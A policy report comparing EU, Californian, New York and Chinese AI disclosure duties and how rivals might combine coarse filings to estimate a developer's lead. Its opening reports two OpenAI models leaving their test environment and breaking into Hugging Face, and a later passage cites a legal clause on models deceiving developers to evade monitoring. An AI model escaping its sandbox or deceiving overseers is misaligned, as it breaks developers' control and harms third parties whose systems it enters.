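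The Hugging Face break-in shows how such an incident can become public anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. But according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's former rapporteur for the Act, complained that the EU learned of the episode from a company blog post. Competitors could already learn from public information that OpenAI was testing models nobody outside the company could use, whatever else its filing contained.

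The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission counts later versions as the same model, so a recent release may also have until then if its base model was on the market before 2 August 2025.

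The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

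Virkkunen did not say which companies received the requests. Huxiu (虎嗅网) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but notes that the Commission has not published a full list.

None of the reported questions was directly about training dates or compute. The requests are also a poor guide to how much the AI Office knows. Virkkunen said some developers did not receive one because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission encourages developers to cooperate informally while they are training systemic-risk models, so it could learn a good deal about unreleased models from conversations that no law specifies. In November it also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

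### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The enacted text, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which includes compute used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past this threshold. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that matter for a lead apply only to large developers.

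A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. A developer that adds safeguards for a capability that no public model has may be preparing for a model that has it, although it could also be responding to a critic or a regulator.

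When a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. All frontier developers must state basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The report does not have to include compute or training dates. "Deploying" means making the model available to a third party, but the law excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating it. A developer can therefore share a model with outside testers for months before it has to publish a report.

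The transparency report could still reveal that a model exceeds 10^26 FLOP if the company says it is publishing the report because the law requires it. The company can avoid this by publishing the same kind of system card for all its models, since the law accepts a system card as a transparency report.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold, so California's law would not have required transparency reports or internal-use summaries for them. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

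The internal-use summary is the Californian filing most likely to contain lead information. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of these risks, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office in writing. The summary could reveal that an unreleased model exists and that staff already depend on it. But SB 53 does not require the developer to name the model, say when it was first used or say how much it speeds up research, so how much the summary reveals will depend largely on how the developer writes it.

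A frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident report form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. The definition of an incident is narrow, so theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

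In California, a break-in that injures nobody would probably have to qualify under a different clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The European code's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches is much broader. The AI Office may therefore learn about some unreleased models from incident reports that California's office never receives.

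From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. There are so few large developers that this may not hide which one was involved. If the report mentioned one serious incident involving internal use, and the press had covered only one, readers could easily connect the two.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its core duties are nearly the same as those of California's SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as the inspiration for similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Under both laws, a large developer must publish a framework and transparency reports, and send a state office quarterly summaries on internal use. In California, a developer can change the schedule for these summaries by giving written notice, while New York requires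 the office's agreement, according to the April 2026 text of *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026). New York's rule makes it harder for a developer to report so rarely that its summaries are out of date when they arrive.

The incident deadline is also much shorter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The office will start reporting annually in 2028, a year later than California. Its reports can include anonymised incidents and any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

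New York's main addition is an ownership statement. A large developer must have a current one to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of a frontier model or other reported facts change.

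The office will publish the names of the large developers that have filed. Listing Anthropic or OpenAI reveals nothing new, since both are widely known to train frontier models. A less familiar name would suggest that the company had trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A rival might learn of a new competitor this way before it had released anything at that scale.

Illinois's SB 315 explicitly covers developing models as well as deploying them, according to 虎嗅网. It also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

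### The filings compared

The table assumes that the developer has signed the EU's code of practice and is a large frontier developer under both state laws.

| Filing | Trigger and deadline | Who sees it | What it reveals about a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** threshold notification | Within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer learns that it will | AI Office | A large pretraining run has recently begun or is about to |
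| **EU:** list of systemic-risk models | The Commission must keep it up to date | Public, once the Commission publishes it | A new model, if the Commission lists it before release |
| **EU:** training-content summary | When the model goes on the European market | Public | Very little |
| **EU:** technical documentation | On request | AI Office | Architecture and energy use, which help in estimating compute |
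| **EU:** safety framework with forecasts | At least two weeks before release; to the AI Office within five business days of approval | AI Office in full; public summary where necessary | When the developer expects to reach its next risk tier |
| **EU:** model report | By release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | AI Office in full; public summary where necessary | Test results, use of the model in AI development, and plans for the next six months |
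| **EU:** incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | An unreleased model, if one was involved |
| **California:** framework | Yearly review; within 30 days of a material change | Public | Capabilities the developer is preparing for |
| **California:** transparency report | At or before deployment | Public | Assessed risks at release; possibly that compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP |
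| **California:** internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | Possibly the existence and risks of an unreleased model |
| **California:** incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Whether the incident involved internal use |
| **California:** annual incident report | From January 2027 | Legislature and governor | Little, unless readers can identify the developer |
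| **New York:** framework and transparency report | Broadly as in California | Public | As in California |
| **New York:** internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | State office | As in California |
| **New York:** incident report | Within 72 hours | State office | As in California |
| **New York:** ownership statement | Before frontier work in the state; renewal every two years or after a material change | State office; the public sees a list of developers | A new company at the frontier |
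| **New York:** annual report | From January 2028 | Governor and legislative leaders | Little, unless readers can identify the developer |

### Where the laws overlap and where they diverge

The duplication is greatest in the frameworks. METR (2025) marked which passages in a November 2025 version of its template come from the EU code and which from SB 53, so a developer can write one document for both. An observer learns nothing from a second identical copy. The AI Office's copy is more valuable because it is unredacted and contains the forecasts, for which SB 53 has no equivalent.

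Incident reports overlap as well. If a serious cybersecurity breach met all three definitions of a reportable incident, the developer would have 72 hours to report it in New York, five days in the EU and 15 days in California. The later reports might add detail, but they would describe the same event, so a regulator that received only one would still have most of the information.

The compute thresholds are further apart. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold but below the American one. Its developer must send the AI Office a notice and a model report, but neither state law requires a transparency report for it.

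The largest difference is when each authority finds out. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a cluster performing 10^20 useful operations per second. It settles the plan on 1 March 2027 and starts training on 8 March. The European notice is due by 15 March. The run passes 10^26 FLOP around 19 March and ends around 12 April. Staff begin using the model on 3 May. The developer sends its quarterly summaries to California and New York on 30 June and releases the model on 19 July.

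The AI Office knows about the model at least 18 weeks before the public does. If the developer released its previous model in February, the report on that model may already have outlined what was coming. The two American offices get less than three weeks' notice, and only if the developer has assessed the new model's internal risks and mentions the model in the June summaries. If the summaries were instead due every six months, with the next ones in September, both offices could first learn about the model from its public launch.

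## What does China's regime reveal, and which developers report to several authorities?

The European and American duties depend mainly on how much compute a developer uses, while the Chinese duties depend on whether the public can use the system. A Chinese developer must therefore file extensive information about each chatbot it wants to launch, but need not file anything about a model that only its own staff use. The authorities publish a small part of these filings, which is a poor indicator of how capable the models are.

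China has no general AI law. The State Council has had one in its legislative plan since 2023, but it was not in force in October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The duties come from a series of administrative rules. The first took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms. Two more followed in 2023, the first covering synthetic media and the second covering generative AI as a whole.

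### Two filings for one chatbot

A company that launches a generative AI service in China normally has to file the algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration and the service itself with the administration's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*).

The duty formally covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, but the rules define neither criterion. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) finds that in practice it covers every AI service open to the Chinese public, wherever the developer is based. That includes APIs, which let other companies' software use a model. A company that does not file may be unable to launch, and some app stores refuse new apps without a registration number.

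The algorithm filing is a standard online procedure. The company names a responsible employee, describes the algorithm and completes a security self-assessment on the administration's template. It also reports which products use the algorithm and how many people use them each month. For a large model, it adds its rules for annotating training data, the keywords it blocks and the test sets it uses to evaluate the model. Local officials then consult the company and test the model, sometimes repeatedly, although Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this stage. The company has ten working days to report any later change to its filing.

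The administration can therefore examine a model before the public can use it, which California's and New York's laws do not let their offices do. But the self-assessment for generative AI concentrates on national security, misinformation and harmful output rather than on whether a developer has a lead. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

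The larger gap concerns unreleased models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the 2023 measures on generative AI apply to public services and not to internal research and use. They have no equivalent of the internal-use summaries that California and New York require. If a Chinese company's staff used a much better model for four months before its launch, these measures would not require the company to disclose the model until it applied for release. The administration might still hear about the model informally, as the AI Office might in Europe.

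### What a published entry reveals

The public can see six fields of the algorithm filing: the algorithm's name, category and main purpose, the company's name, the product's name, and the filing number. The administration releases approved entries in batches, as Word documents that readers have to download and compile themselves. By November 2025, these documents listed 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 companies and other organisations.

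None of the six fields gives compute, model size or test results, and readers cannot infer these from the number of entries either. Tencent had 33 entries and DeepSeek had two, although DeepSeek's model of January 2025 had drawn far more attention abroad than any of Tencent's. A company with many products needs many entries, and some companies have a financial reason to register more, because Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm.

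The timing of an entry can give early warning of a launch, because a company has to file before it launches. DeepSeek first appeared in the batch for June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous, but that entry probably concerned one of the other models it already had in public use. A careful reader could have learned from the entry that DeepSeek meant to serve the Chinese public, but nothing about the model that followed in January. DeepSeek also released several models while it accumulated its two entries, so a new model evidently does not always produce a new entry.

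The administration publishes separate lists of the generative AI services that have completed their filing. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) names DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the services listed in March 2025. By the end of that year, the total had reached 748 services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

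Services appear on these lists after delays that vary widely. The administration announced the 48 new services for January and February 2026 on 17 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The next list, with 72 services for March and April, followed on 13 May. A service that completed its filing on 1 January would therefore have waited 75 days to appear, while one that completed it on 30 April would have waited 13. Many services could have launched before they were listed, in which case competitors learned nothing new from the list.

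Provincial offices can list services sooner than the central office does, so checking both can give earlier notice of a Chinese launch. 智通財經 (2025), a financial news service, reported on 31 December 2025 that Beijing had added four services, bringing its total to 209 as of that day.

Even an exact approval date would be a weak guide to when the developer had a working model, because approval times can vary with the rounds of consultation and testing. If a service was approved in April, the company had a version ready by February if the process took two months, or by the previous October if it took six. The entry would be the same in both cases. It would establish only that some version of the service existed by the approval date, and a rival would still have to test the product to find out how good it was.

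An observer can learn more by combining the lists with the products. Apps that run on a registered service must display the model's name and filing number, according to 智通財經, and local offices had registered 435 such apps and functions by the end of 2025. A competitor could match the filing numbers to count how many apps depend on each developer's model. This is a mosaic in the proper sense, but it reveals a developer's commercial reach rather than its technical progress, since a company with many customers can still be a year behind technically.

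### Registration before export

A second source of information appeared on 16 October 2026, when China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft was open for public comment until 15 November, but the ministries' announcement (商务部、科技部, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026) immediately required companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

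The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The company reports who will receive the technology and in which country, what it is for and how much the deal is worth.

Rong (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out which large models the draft would restrict. A model qualifies if it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The draft would also restrict models trained on data that China classes as "important" and prohibit the export of those trained on its "core" data, whatever their size.

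Most ordinary business abroad falls outside these controls. Chinese companies can keep serving foreign customers through APIs, apps and websites, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. But installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. Publishing a model's weights would qualify for an automatic licence, and technology that is already public is exempt.

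If a company registers an unpublished model, the ministry learns that the company thinks the model may meet one of the criteria. This lead information is coarse, because a model with 2 trillion parameters can be much less capable than one that ranks in the top ten, and the basic registration details do not include compute or a training date. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that exporters must judge for themselves whether the duty covers them, so a cautious company might also register a model that falls short of every threshold.

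The announcement does not provide for a public list of registrations, but two became public within a week. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天, 2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then released technology openly and licensed it overseas. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

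The account did not identify the technology. Since published technology is exempt, a rival might infer that DeepSeek still had something unpublished in mid-October. But the duty also covers exports already under way, and DeepSeek may simply have been careful. The episode is better evidence about confidentiality, because the account disclosed who had registered while trying to reassure readers that China was not closing its doors. Officials in any country may find such examples useful when defending a new rule.

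### Six developers and four authorities

The next table compares three American and three Chinese developers. The European column covers the duties for models with systemic risk, and the two American columns cover the duties of large frontier developers. "Yes" means public evidence leaves little doubt. Most of the European and American entries are inferences from what is known about each company, because there are no official lists of covered developers.

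| Developer | European Union | California | New York, from January 2027 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably nothing for its main models |
| **Anthropic** | Yes | Yes, but most of its 2026 models are below 10^26 FLOP | As in California | Probably nothing |
| **Google** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably nothing for Gemini |
| **Alibaba** | Possibly; compute unknown | Passes the revenue test; compute unknown | As in California | Both filings required; export registration for some unpublished technology |
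| **Moonshot** | Possibly; compute unknown | Compute and revenue unknown | As in California | As for Alibaba |
| **DeepSeek** | Possibly; compute unknown | Compute and revenue unknown | As in California | On both public lists; reported export registration |

The three American companies sell their models in Europe and earn far more than the states' revenue threshold for large developers. Anthropic is the least obvious case because of its compute, but Kaplan's statement that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP suggests that at least one did not, and one is enough to make it a frontier developer.

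American developers probably file little or nothing in China because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not generally offer their main models to the public on the mainland. Chinese law does not exempt foreign models, but a developer without a public service has nothing to file. The five companies with the most entries in the algorithm registry are all Chinese, although one of them, Xiaobing, began at Microsoft Research Asia. This is weak evidence that American developers are absent, since a company with one or two entries would rank well below the top five. Searching the published lists for American names would be a better test, but it could miss services built on American models that Chinese partners had registered under their own names.

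Chinese developers are more likely to owe duties in two places. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk. Europeans can use all three Chinese developers' models, so the open question is whether any of those models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

Rong reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. These totals are not enough to estimate training compute, because models this large typically use only a small share of their parameters at a time. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text.

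Suppose a model with 2 trillion parameters uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold, although later reinforcement learning could push it over. With 100 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the total would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold but less than a quarter of the American one. A model can therefore be large enough for China to restrict its export without triggering a threshold notification in the EU or any duty in California or New York.

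At least some of these models probably fall below the American compute thresholds. Chinese developers have had less access to advanced chips and, like Anthropic, may not need that much compute. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by compute, not nationality, so a larger training run could bring Alibaba under the law. It is unclear whether California could enforce its rules against a company that keeps its researchers and computers in China.

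A Chinese developer with legal duties in Europe may still tell the AI Office less than an American one. If it has not signed the EU's code of practice, its filings might not include capability forecasts or plans for the next six months.

### What Beijing and Washington can see

The overlap is therefore mostly between the EU and American states. The same three American companies report to the EU and California, and will soon report to New York, often about the same models. Few if any of them report to the Chinese government, which has to learn about American developers from what they publish, from testing their released models and from espionage.

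Washington can learn far more about Chinese developers from open weights than from the public lists. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, study its architecture and test it for as long as they like. A list entry adds very little to that. When a company keeps its weights private, as Baidu does with ERNIE 5.0, outsiders can test only the service the company offers, much as they do with American models.

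The difference between the regimes matters most for unreleased models. When an American developer trains one, European and American law can produce a confidential record of it in as many as three government offices. A Chinese developer that trains one for internal use need not file anything with the Cyberspace Administration. A Chinese intelligence service could therefore try to obtain filings about American models, while an American service would more often have to get the information from the Chinese company itself.

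If Moonshot or DeepSeek trained a model for the European market using more than 10^25 FLOP, it would have to notify the EU's AI Office. The Office might then learn about a new Chinese model before the developer had begun its filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

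## How can several coarse disclosures produce a precise estimate?

A coarse filing leaves doubt about when something happened or how large it was. An observer with several filings can rule out every possibility that any one of them excludes, and sometimes very few remain. How many remain depends on whether the filings differ, whether they are accurate and what the observer already knew. The worked examples use invented developers, dates and quantities.

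### Overlapping date ranges

Suppose developers A and B must each notify a regulator within two weeks of passing the same compute threshold. B's notice arrives on day 14 and A's on day 74. If both met the deadline and neither gave notice in advance, B passed the threshold between day 0 and day 14, and A passed it between day 60 and day 74.

B's lead, measured between these two dates, is shortest if B passed as late as possible and A as early as possible, which gives 60 − 14 = 46 days. The opposite case gives the longest lead, 74 − 0 = 74 days. The range is 28 days wide, twice the width of either window, because both dates are uncertain. But the extremes are unlikely. If every moment in each window is equally likely and the two delays are unrelated, there is a 75% chance that the lead is between 53 and 67 days.

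Now suppose B must also notify another regulator, with the same threshold and deadline, and this notice arrives on day 23. By itself, it shows that B passed the threshold between day 9 and day 23. The day-14 notice rules out any date after day 14, so the two notices together narrow the window from two weeks to the five days between day 9 and day 14. The lead is now 46 to 65 days.

If B had sent both notices on day 14, the second would have given the same window as the first. The observer gains only because B waited nine days longer to notify one regulator than the other. If the delays were random and unrelated, a second notice would narrow a 14-day window to about nine days on average, and a third would narrow it to seven. A real company is more likely to have one legal team that sends every notice on the same afternoon, in which case an observer learns nothing from the extra notices.

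| What the observer has | When B passed | When A passed | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice from each developer | Days 0–14 | Days 60–74 | 46–74 days |
| The same, plus a duplicate notice from B on day 14 | Days 0–14 | Days 60–74 | 46–74 days |
| One notice from each, plus another from B on day 23 | Days 9–14 | Days 60–74 | 46–65 days |
| The same, plus another from A on day 82 | Days 9–14 | Days 68–74 | 54–65 days |
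| Both of B's notices, and A's own records showing day 70 | Days 9–14 | Day 70 | 56–61 days |

In the last row, the observer is A itself, so only the uncertainty about B remains. Two coarse notices are then enough to estimate the lead to within five days.

Neither California nor New York requires a threshold notice, so in practice the additional range would have to come from another source, such as a public statement. Anthropic announced its delay of at least six weeks on 30 November, so competitors know that its next pretraining run will not start before about 11 January 2027. The model's release will give them a date by which training must have finished.

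The weakest assumption in the example is that developers give notice only after they pass the threshold. The EU duty can arise earlier, once a developer knows that its model will pass it. Suppose B gave notice on day 14, when it committed the computing power, but did not pass the threshold until day 45. If A passed on day 60, B's real lead was 15 days, outside the calculated range of 46 to 74. To avoid this mistake, the observer would have to know how early each developer gives notice.

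A gap between threshold dates is also a poor measure of capability. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the following months, so a company can pass it without being at the frontier. A frontier developer passes the threshold about a day into a run, so the date mainly shows when training began. If A started two months after B but trained a larger model or had better algorithms, A could still end up with the more capable model.

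### Two thresholds and a rate of training

Filings about different thresholds can reveal how fast a developer is training. Suppose B's EU notice arrives on day 14 and is on time, so B's model had not passed 10^25 FLOP before day 0. On day 120, B releases the model with a transparency report confirming that it took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. B therefore performed at least 9 × 10^25 operations in at most 120 days:

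(10^26 − 10^25) ÷ 120 days = 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP per day

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so this is about 8.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a run at a steady rate needed at least 22,000 chips. Neither filing mentions chips. Each shows only that the model was below or above some threshold on some date.

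The estimate's main weakness is that it has no upper limit. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second, more than eleven times the minimum, would fit the same two filings. The number of chips also depends on a guess about their speed. With newer chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations per second, the minimum falls to about 8,700 chips.

B may also not have trained steadily. If it paused for half of the 120 days, it needed at least 43,000 of the slower chips while training. The lower bound still holds in that case, but it is a worse guide to the size of the cluster. The bound also holds if B filed notice before passing 10^25 FLOP, because B then had even less time to do the remaining work.

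Later training is a more serious problem. European and Californian rules both count compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards their thresholds. B might have done much of this work on other machines, so the figure of 22,000 chips may not match the size of any one cluster. The two rules also differ slightly in what they count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include compute for generating unpublished synthetic training data, which the Californian definition does not mention, so subtracting one threshold from the other gives only an approximate result.

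Most observers could not do the calculation, because the EU notice is confidential. But anyone who obtained the notice would learn much more than its date. Under the guidelines, the developer should give its compute estimate to two significant figures, and the estimate may be off by up to 30%. If B's notice gives a planned total of 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, the true total should be between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If B finished by day 120, it needed at least 48,000 chips, more than twice the previous minimum.

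To find a maximum, the observer would also need to know the shortest time the training could have taken. Evidence that it lasted at least 60 days would limit the average number of chips to about 188,000, which still leaves a fourfold range. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so a developer might try to file only a lower bound.

### How much an additional item is worth

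Information theory provides a general way to measure what a filing adds. The mutual information between a lead L and an item X, written I(L; X), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about L. The usual unit is the bit, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. For two items, X and Y, the total is:

I(L; X, Y) = I(L; X) + I(L; Y given X)

The last term is the marginal information in Y, which is what Y adds for someone who already has X. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) uses the same quantity as the test for whether another report counts as new evidence. If it is zero, the report adds nothing, even if its wording is original.

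Suppose B's lead is one, two, three or four months, all equally likely. The observer needs two bits to determine it. An item showing that the lead is at least three months rules out half the possibilities, so it provides one bit. A copy of that item also provides one bit to someone who has seen nothing else, but it is redundant for someone who has the original and provides zero bits. An item showing that the lead is an even number of months would provide one bit to either person, and together with the original it would show that the lead is exactly four months.

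Items can also determine an answer together even when each reveals nothing about it alone. Williams and Beer (2010) call this synergy in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. Their example is exclusive-or, a logical operation whose result depends on whether two yes-or-no values differ.

Two dates can also reveal together what neither reveals alone. Suppose A and B each finished training in either January or April, with equal and independent chances, and an observer wants to know whether they finished in the same month or three months apart. Learning only that B finished in January does not help, because A is still equally likely to have finished in either month. Learning only A's month is uninformative for the same reason. Once the observer knows one month, learning the other provides one bit of information, which settles the question.

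Most real cases are less extreme. If the observer also wants to know who is ahead, B's month helps a little, since a developer that finished in January can't be behind. The month then gives half a bit of information to an observer who knows nothing else, and a full bit to one who already knows A's month, as A does. The yes-or-no answers in *Halkin* were dangerous for a similar reason, because a foreign organisation had its own records of which cable it had used.

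Williams and Beer divide the information from two items into the parts unique to each, the part they share, and the synergistic part, which is available only from the two together. A filing read alone gives an observer its unique part and the shared part. If the observer already has the other filing, it adds its unique part and the synergistic part. A regulator that examines each filing separately will therefore overestimate the danger of duplicates and underestimate the danger of filings that complement each other.

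These quantities are averages over what an item might contain, so a particular filing can reveal more or less than the average. Before B's additional notice arrived, nobody could have known whether it would shorten the window by nine days or not at all.

### When sources share an error

Real sources are seldom as reliable as the notices in these examples, so an observer has to weigh the evidence instead of using it to rule out possibilities. The standard method is Bayesian updating, in which the observer starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

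Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that B has an unreleased model. A source that is right 70% of the time reports that B has one. This report is 70 ÷ 30 = 2.33 times as likely if the model exists as if it does not, so the odds rise from 1 to 2.33, a probability of 70%. If another source of the same quality independently agrees, the observer multiplies the odds by 2.33 again to get 5.44, a probability of 84.5%.

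However, if the other source copied the original report, it would have agreed whether or not the model existed, so the observer should multiply by one and the probability stays at 70%. Bara uses these numbers to prove that an observer cannot always tell from the reports alone which answer is right. Any fixed response to two matching reports is wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of the two cases.

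An observer of AI developers would often face this problem. Two newspapers may have interviewed the same engineer. One team may write a developer's summaries for California and New York from the same internal assessment, and the summaries can look like independent evidence because the two states use different forms.

Sources can also be partly independent. Suppose 16 analysts estimate B's lead. They all assume the same starting date for B's training, which is typically wrong by 20 days, and each analyst makes a separate error that is also typically 20 days. Averaging cancels most of the separate errors but does nothing about the shared one. In Bara's model, the variance of the average (the square of its typical error) is:

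(shared error)² + (separate error)² ÷ number of estimates

This gives a typical error of about 28 days for one estimate and about 21 days for the average of 16. Someone who treated the estimates as independent would divide 28 by the square root of 16 and report an error of only seven days.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, often very few. Here, the 16 analysts are equivalent to slightly less than two independent analysts, and adding more would never raise that number above two.

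Bara tested this problem with a small language model, which read invented memos about companies' revenue and reported estimates. Bara then used these reports to calculate ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. With one report per company, they did 94% of the time. With 32 reports drawn from a single memo but treated as independent, only 26.3% of the ranges contained the true figure. When each of 16 reports came from a different memo, the proportion was 92.7%, which suggests that the shared source, not the number of reports, caused the problem. Grouping reports with similar wording did not solve it, because the groups depended much more on how the model had phrased the reports than on whether they had a common source.

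A shared error can also affect legal notices. Suppose B misread the rules and filed both notices late. It passed the threshold on day −6, and the notices arrived on days 14 and 23. The observer, assuming both were on time, would conclude that B passed between day 9 and day 14 and led by 46 to 65 days. The real lead was 66 to 80 days. The day-14 notice alone would have given a range of 46 to 74 days, which includes part of the true range, so the additional notice made the estimate narrower but less accurate.

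The observer can sometimes detect the mistake by comparing the filings. If B's other notice had arrived on day 30, its window would have been days 16 to 30, which does not overlap with days 0 to 14. The observer would then know that at least one notice was late or that the notices concerned different events. But if all of B's notices are late by a similar amount, the windows still overlap and the comparison doesn't reveal the mistake.

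### Attacks on anonymised databases

The closest formal research concerns organisations that separately publish coarse data about some of the same people. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals in one city. Each hospital publishes its discharge records with ranges instead of exact ages and postcodes, so that several patients fit each description. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode, and that she recently visited both hospitals. The four records from one hospital that could be hers list three conditions, and the six from the other list four. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both sets, so the employer learns her diagnosis.

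The employer uses the same method that narrowed B's date, but applies it to medical conditions instead of days. In both cases, each publisher might reasonably think its own release was vague enough.

Ganta and colleagues then tried the attack on two census databases of about 30,000 and 70,000 people. From each database they drew two samples that shared 5,000 people. They anonymised the samples separately, putting everyone in a group of at least five, and treated occupation as the secret. The simulated attacker could find each shared person's group in both samples and compare the occupations listed there.

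Only one possible occupation remained for about 12% of the shared people in the smaller database and about 60% in the larger one. The larger database distinguished 247 occupations and the smaller one 14, so two groups in the smaller database were more likely to have several occupations in common. Narrowing the possibilities can also be harmful when it does not identify the exact occupation. The attacker could reduce the possible occupations to four or fewer for about 95% of the shared people in the larger database.

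Stricter rules for each release did not solve the problem. Ganta and colleagues tested a rule that required a variety of occupations in every group, but two varied lists can still have only one entry in common. An office that checks only its own publications therefore can't guarantee that they are safe when combined with another office's. Larger groups gave better protection, and once groups were large, a third or fourth release made little difference. For AI filings, the equivalent of a large group is a wide range. If two filings each date an event only to the second quarter, an observer who combines them still can't narrow the date further.

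Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that an attacker can reconstruct individual secrets even from inaccurate totals. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains how. Suppose a database contains one yes-or-no secret about each person, and an attacker can ask how many people in any group have a "yes". Each answer may be wrong by up to 5% of the total number of people in the database. The attacker considers every possible list of secrets and discards those that do not fit the answers within that margin. After the attacker has asked about every possible group, any list that remains is correct for at least 80% of the people.

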